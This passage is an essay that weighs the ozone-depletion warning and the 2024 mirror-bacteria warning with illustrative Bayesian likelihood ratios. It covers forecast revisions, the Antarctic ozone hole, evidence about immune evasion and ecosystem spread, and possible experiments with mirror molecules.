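The Academy's estimates of the eventual loss changed a great deal. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives 7.5% for the 1976 report and 16.5% for the 1979 report, which projected half of the damage within thirty years. Jacobs adds that a British government report described such figures as having doubtful significance. A timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) gives 5 to 9% for the March 1982 report and 2 to 4% for the February 1984 report. By then, according to Reason, the Academy thought that total ozone might even increase.

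The central estimate fell by a factor of more than five in five years, without anyone observing the damage. These revisions are only weak evidence about the mechanism, because the panels were arguing about how much ozone the chlorine would destroy. I would give them a likelihood ratio slightly below 1 for the mechanism, only because an estimate close to zero is a little more likely if there is no measurable loss to find.

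They matter much more for the size. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that the Academy's 1982 panel expected 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost. If the harm grows in proportion, a 3% loss means 36,000 to 90,000 cases and a 16.5% loss means about 200,000 to 500,000. An analyst who was nearly sure of the mechanism could still have been wrong by a factor of five about how much stopping the loss was worth. She should have given a range for the size at least as wide as the spread between expert panels, and probably wider, because the panels were all refining the same kind of model.

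In October 1984, eight months after the Academy's lowest estimate, a British group led by Joe Farman detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica in the southern spring. *Nature* published the result in May 1985, and NASA's satellite pictures confirmed it in August. None of the global average estimates had predicted a loss concentrated over one continent in one season. Molina and Rowland's calculation covered only reactions between gases. But they had named this as its weakest point, writing that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere. Chemists later traced the hole to reactions on cloud particles in the very cold polar air.

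This makes the last ratio in the table hard to set. Suppose the hole had a 2% chance of appearing if the mechanism was right. If CFCs were harmless, a natural loss of that size would have had to begin just as chlorine was building up, and a 0.1% chance seems generous. The ratio is then 20, although the hole was unlikely under both hypotheses.

The mechanism is no longer in doubt. CHISE's *Ozone depletion* names manufactured chemicals as the main cause of both the Antarctic hole and a fall of about 4% in the world's total ozone since the late 1970s. The 4% fall doesn't show whether the forecast of 7 to 13% was good, because the forecast assumed a century of further emissions. Governments agreed in September 1987 to control CFCs, as *This Week’s Citation Classic* (1987) records, so nobody will see the full loss. But the forecasts missed the worst loss, which was local and at least ten times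 as deep as the global loss the Academy expected in 1984.

### Checking the ozone calculation

The Academy's first report gets a ratio of only 3 because the panel relied on much of the same chemistry as Molina and Rowland. It still counts as some evidence because a new group could have caught an error. Giving each of the four reports a ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 81 for what was mostly one body of evidence. The satellite pictures don't get their own row because they showed the same hole, though they did rule out a faulty instrument on the ground.

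The claim also didn't need an extra discount for being surprising, because the priors already allowed for how harmless CFCs had seemed. Dividing the odds by ten in 1974 would have cut the higher estimate from 84% to 34% and the lower one from 9% to 1%.

The two chemical findings together multiply the odds by 100, more than any other input. Without them, the analyst would end at 3% or 61%, depending on the prior, even after the hole appeared. The choice of prior matters nearly as much, since the higher prior odds are about 53 times the lower ones. On these illustrative figures, a reasonable person could have been from 23% to 94% sure of the mechanism in 1978, when the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. The country didn't need to wait until 1985 to act, because propellants had substitutes and the gases would stay in the air for decades.

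### What the mirror bacteria warning claims

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) carefully distinguished how confident they were in each claim. They thought mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences and could "potentially" cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They could not rule out the worst outcome, in which such bacteria spread through many ecosystems and infect a substantial fraction of species. They thought the ability to make the organisms was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make them unless compelling evidence of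 safety emerges. Readers who repeat the warning as a forecast of extinction are treating a possibility as a certainty.

For a calculation, the analyst can divide it into claims that someone could in principle check:

- a hardy mirror bacterium would cause lethal infections in healthy people;
- if so, and if it got out, it would spread through many ecosystems;
- if it spread, it would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

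Whether anyone will make such a bacterium is a separate matter, because it depends on what governments and scientists decide.

### A prior for lethal infection

Most kinds of bacteria never make anyone ill, which suggests a low prior. But many are harmless partly because the immune system kills them, and whether it would kill a mirror bacterium is the question in dispute. An alternative reference class is people with immune deficiencies. *Mirror Bacteria*, an article from the American Society for Microbiology, quotes a scientist who co-wrote the warning as saying that a few gaps in a person's defences can turn even benign bacteria into pathogens. An analyst who started from that class would already be assuming immune failure, and so couldn't count the evidence for it again.

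Earlier expert opinion suggested that mirror life would be safe. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that the geneticist George Church, asked about mirror pathogens in 2010, at first replied that they could not infect us. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis, proposed that mirror life could be a contained system with no effect on other life. These opinions are weak evidence of safety because they came before anyone had looked closely, and Church later signed the warning. An illustrative range of 1% to 10% takes into account that most bacteria are harmless and that they may be a poor guide to something so foreign.

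The analyst could instead start from the share of past warnings that proved right, as long as she then left the 2024 warning out of her evidence.

### The evidence so far

| Evidence | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with mirror proteins | 4 | 4% | 31% |
| The 2024 analysis, beyond those experiments | 3 | 11% | 57% |
| Defences that might still work | 0.5 | 6% | 40% |
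| Assessments of 2025 and 2026 | 1.5 | 8% | 50% |

Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally lets the immune system display fragments of an invader, and that they don't reliably provoke antibodies. We would almost certainly see these results if mirror bacteria could kill healthy people. We might also see them one time in four if mirror bacteria couldn't, because other defences might be enough.

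The 2024 analysis deserves some weight because its 38 authors had little to gain from the conclusion. Most say they were sceptical at first. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had hoped to help create mirror life and now argue against it. But Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, whose biosecurity work included the question. If a funder looks into twenty harmless technologies, and each has a 5% chance of yielding a persuasive case for disaster, there is a 64% chance of at least one such case. A ratio of 3 allows for both considerations.

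Several defences depend less on handedness. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that, even according to the warning itself, part of the complement system, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes, might respond to mirror bacteria. Nobody knows whether the cells that swallow and kill microbes could also respond. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025) adds that reactive oxygen compounds should remain effective, though they may act more slowly.

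The anthrax bacterium also provides a partial natural test, because its capsule is made of a right-handed amino acid. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, describe a vaccine based on that material that produced antibodies and helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. They conclude that mammals wouldn't be completely defenceless, but that relying on this kind of response for survival is "likely not ideal". The analyst should expect some working defences whether or not they would be sufficient, so the ratio is a half rather than much smaller.

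### Many assessments, few independent ones

Official bodies and scientists have mostly taken the warning seriously. Stanford CISAC's *The Possible Peril of Engineered ‘Mirror Life’* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee called in July 2025 for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror organisms as extraordinarily high. Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the organisms' risks far outweigh their benefits. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention the only reliable defence.

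Others were more reserved. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, stressed the technical barriers and did not endorse a moratorium. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 workshop at which one participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another wanted research to reduce disagreement among experts. According to slides from the workshop, the proposed hazards mostly depend on the assumptions that mirror life would have few predators and that the immune system would not recognize it.

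These documents are less independent than their number suggests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* shows that RAND's researchers treated the existing expert assessment as the reason to start planning. Imperiale and Casadevall base their account of the danger on the 2024 paper. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of eleven of that paper's authors, requested the workshop. The fund also sponsored the immunology meeting session where Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, compared possible infections to severe immune deficiencies.

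None of this is improper, and the assessments might well have exposed a fatal flaw in the argument. Because they didn't, the analyst gives them a combined ratio of about 1.5. If she instead gave a ratio of 3 to each of the four that favour prevention (UNESCO's, the UN board's, Imperiale and Casadevall's, and RAND's), she would end at 83% or 98% instead of 8% or 50%, on the basis of hardly any new biology.

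### From infection to catastrophe

Nearly all of this evidence concerns infection, and there are separate doubts about spread. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. Supporters of the warning accept part of this. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says the organism would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. Adamala and her colleagues reply that many places would have enough food, and that freedom from viruses and many predators might offset the remaining disadvantage. No one has measured the net effect.

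| Step, assuming the ones before it (illustrative) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal infections in healthy people | 8% | 50% |
| Spread through many ecosystems after a release | 5% | 40% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 1 in 2,400 | 10% |

The two totals differ by a factor of 240. Spread contributes most to the gap, because raising it from 5% to 40% multiplies the total by eight, while the ranges for infection and the final step multiply it by six and five. More immunology research can't remove this uncertainty, because even if lethal infection were certain, the total would still lie anywhere between 0.5% and 20%.

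The totals also assume that someone makes a mirror bacterium and it escapes. Two of the warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years. Suppose the chance of creation and release within thirty years is 20% if nobody restricts the work and 2% if governments do. The risk of the catastrophe in that period is then between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 50 without restrictions, and a tenth of that with restrictions. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out policy responses as of July 2026.

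Ellington thinks the alarm is premature and compares it to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime thirty years later. He worries that governments will stifle useful research. This worry would be a strong objection to a ban on mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting medicines, but Adamala and her colleagues propose no new restrictions on most of that work. They argue that mirror organisms themselves would offer few benefits that people can't get in other ways. If that is right, we would lose little by not making them, and even the lower figure could justify that choice.

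### Which parts deserved a low prior

Neither mechanism conflicts with well-established knowledge about how causes work. Chemists had measured, or could measure, the rate of each reaction in the ozone warning, and biologists have known since the nineteenth century that molecules of the wrong handedness often don't fit. It was reasonable to set a low prior on the unsupported details. For ozone, these were the percentage lost and the assumption that the loss would be spread over the globe, and for mirror bacteria, they are the invasion of many ecosystems and the number of deaths.

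However, the mirror warning has a weaker mechanism than the ozone warning had in 1974. Chlorine could destroy ozone through a short chain of known reactions, but a mirror infection would be lethal only if all the remaining defences together were too weak or too slow, and nobody has measured whether they are. CFCs were also already in the air in 1974, so scientists could check how much had accumulated, whereas no mirror bacteria exist to sample.

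The Antarctic ozone hole is a reason to expect surprises in how the harm occurs. The 1974 calculation left out a process that made the damage far worse in one place. The mirror analysis could be missing something that would make the organisms harmless, or that would leave people mostly safe while killing insects, which have no adaptive immune system.

### What could move the open claim

Another decade without a mirror outbreak should not change the probability assigned to the risk, because both sides expect no outbreak before a mirror organism exists. Waiting for an equivalent of Farman's measurement would also be a mistake, because RAND warns that containment could be impossible once a viable mirror organism exists.

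The most useful tests would use mirror molecules, which carry little risk because they can't reproduce. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror components that both sides had agreed on beforehand. Suppose immune cells cleared this material about as fast as ordinary material, and this result is ten times as likely if mirror bacteria couldn't kill healthy people. An 8% estimate for lethal infection would then drop to about 1%, and a 50% estimate to 9%. If the cells instead ignored the material, a result perhaps three times as likely if the danger is real, the same estimates would rise to 21% and 75%. Adamala and her colleagues also favour studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and say that none of this work requires making a mirror bacterium.

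For spread, the analyst would want to know whether amoebae and other microbes that eat bacteria can digest mirror material. Imperiale and Casadevall raise the more remote possibility that some microbes could already use mirror-image molecules, since about 99% of microbes won't grow in standard laboratory cultures. They have no evidence that any do. Finding one living in ordinary soil would show that the biosphere can cope with at least some mirror life, and the estimate for spread should fall sharply. A search that found nothing would change the estimate much less, because the consensus is already that no such life exists.
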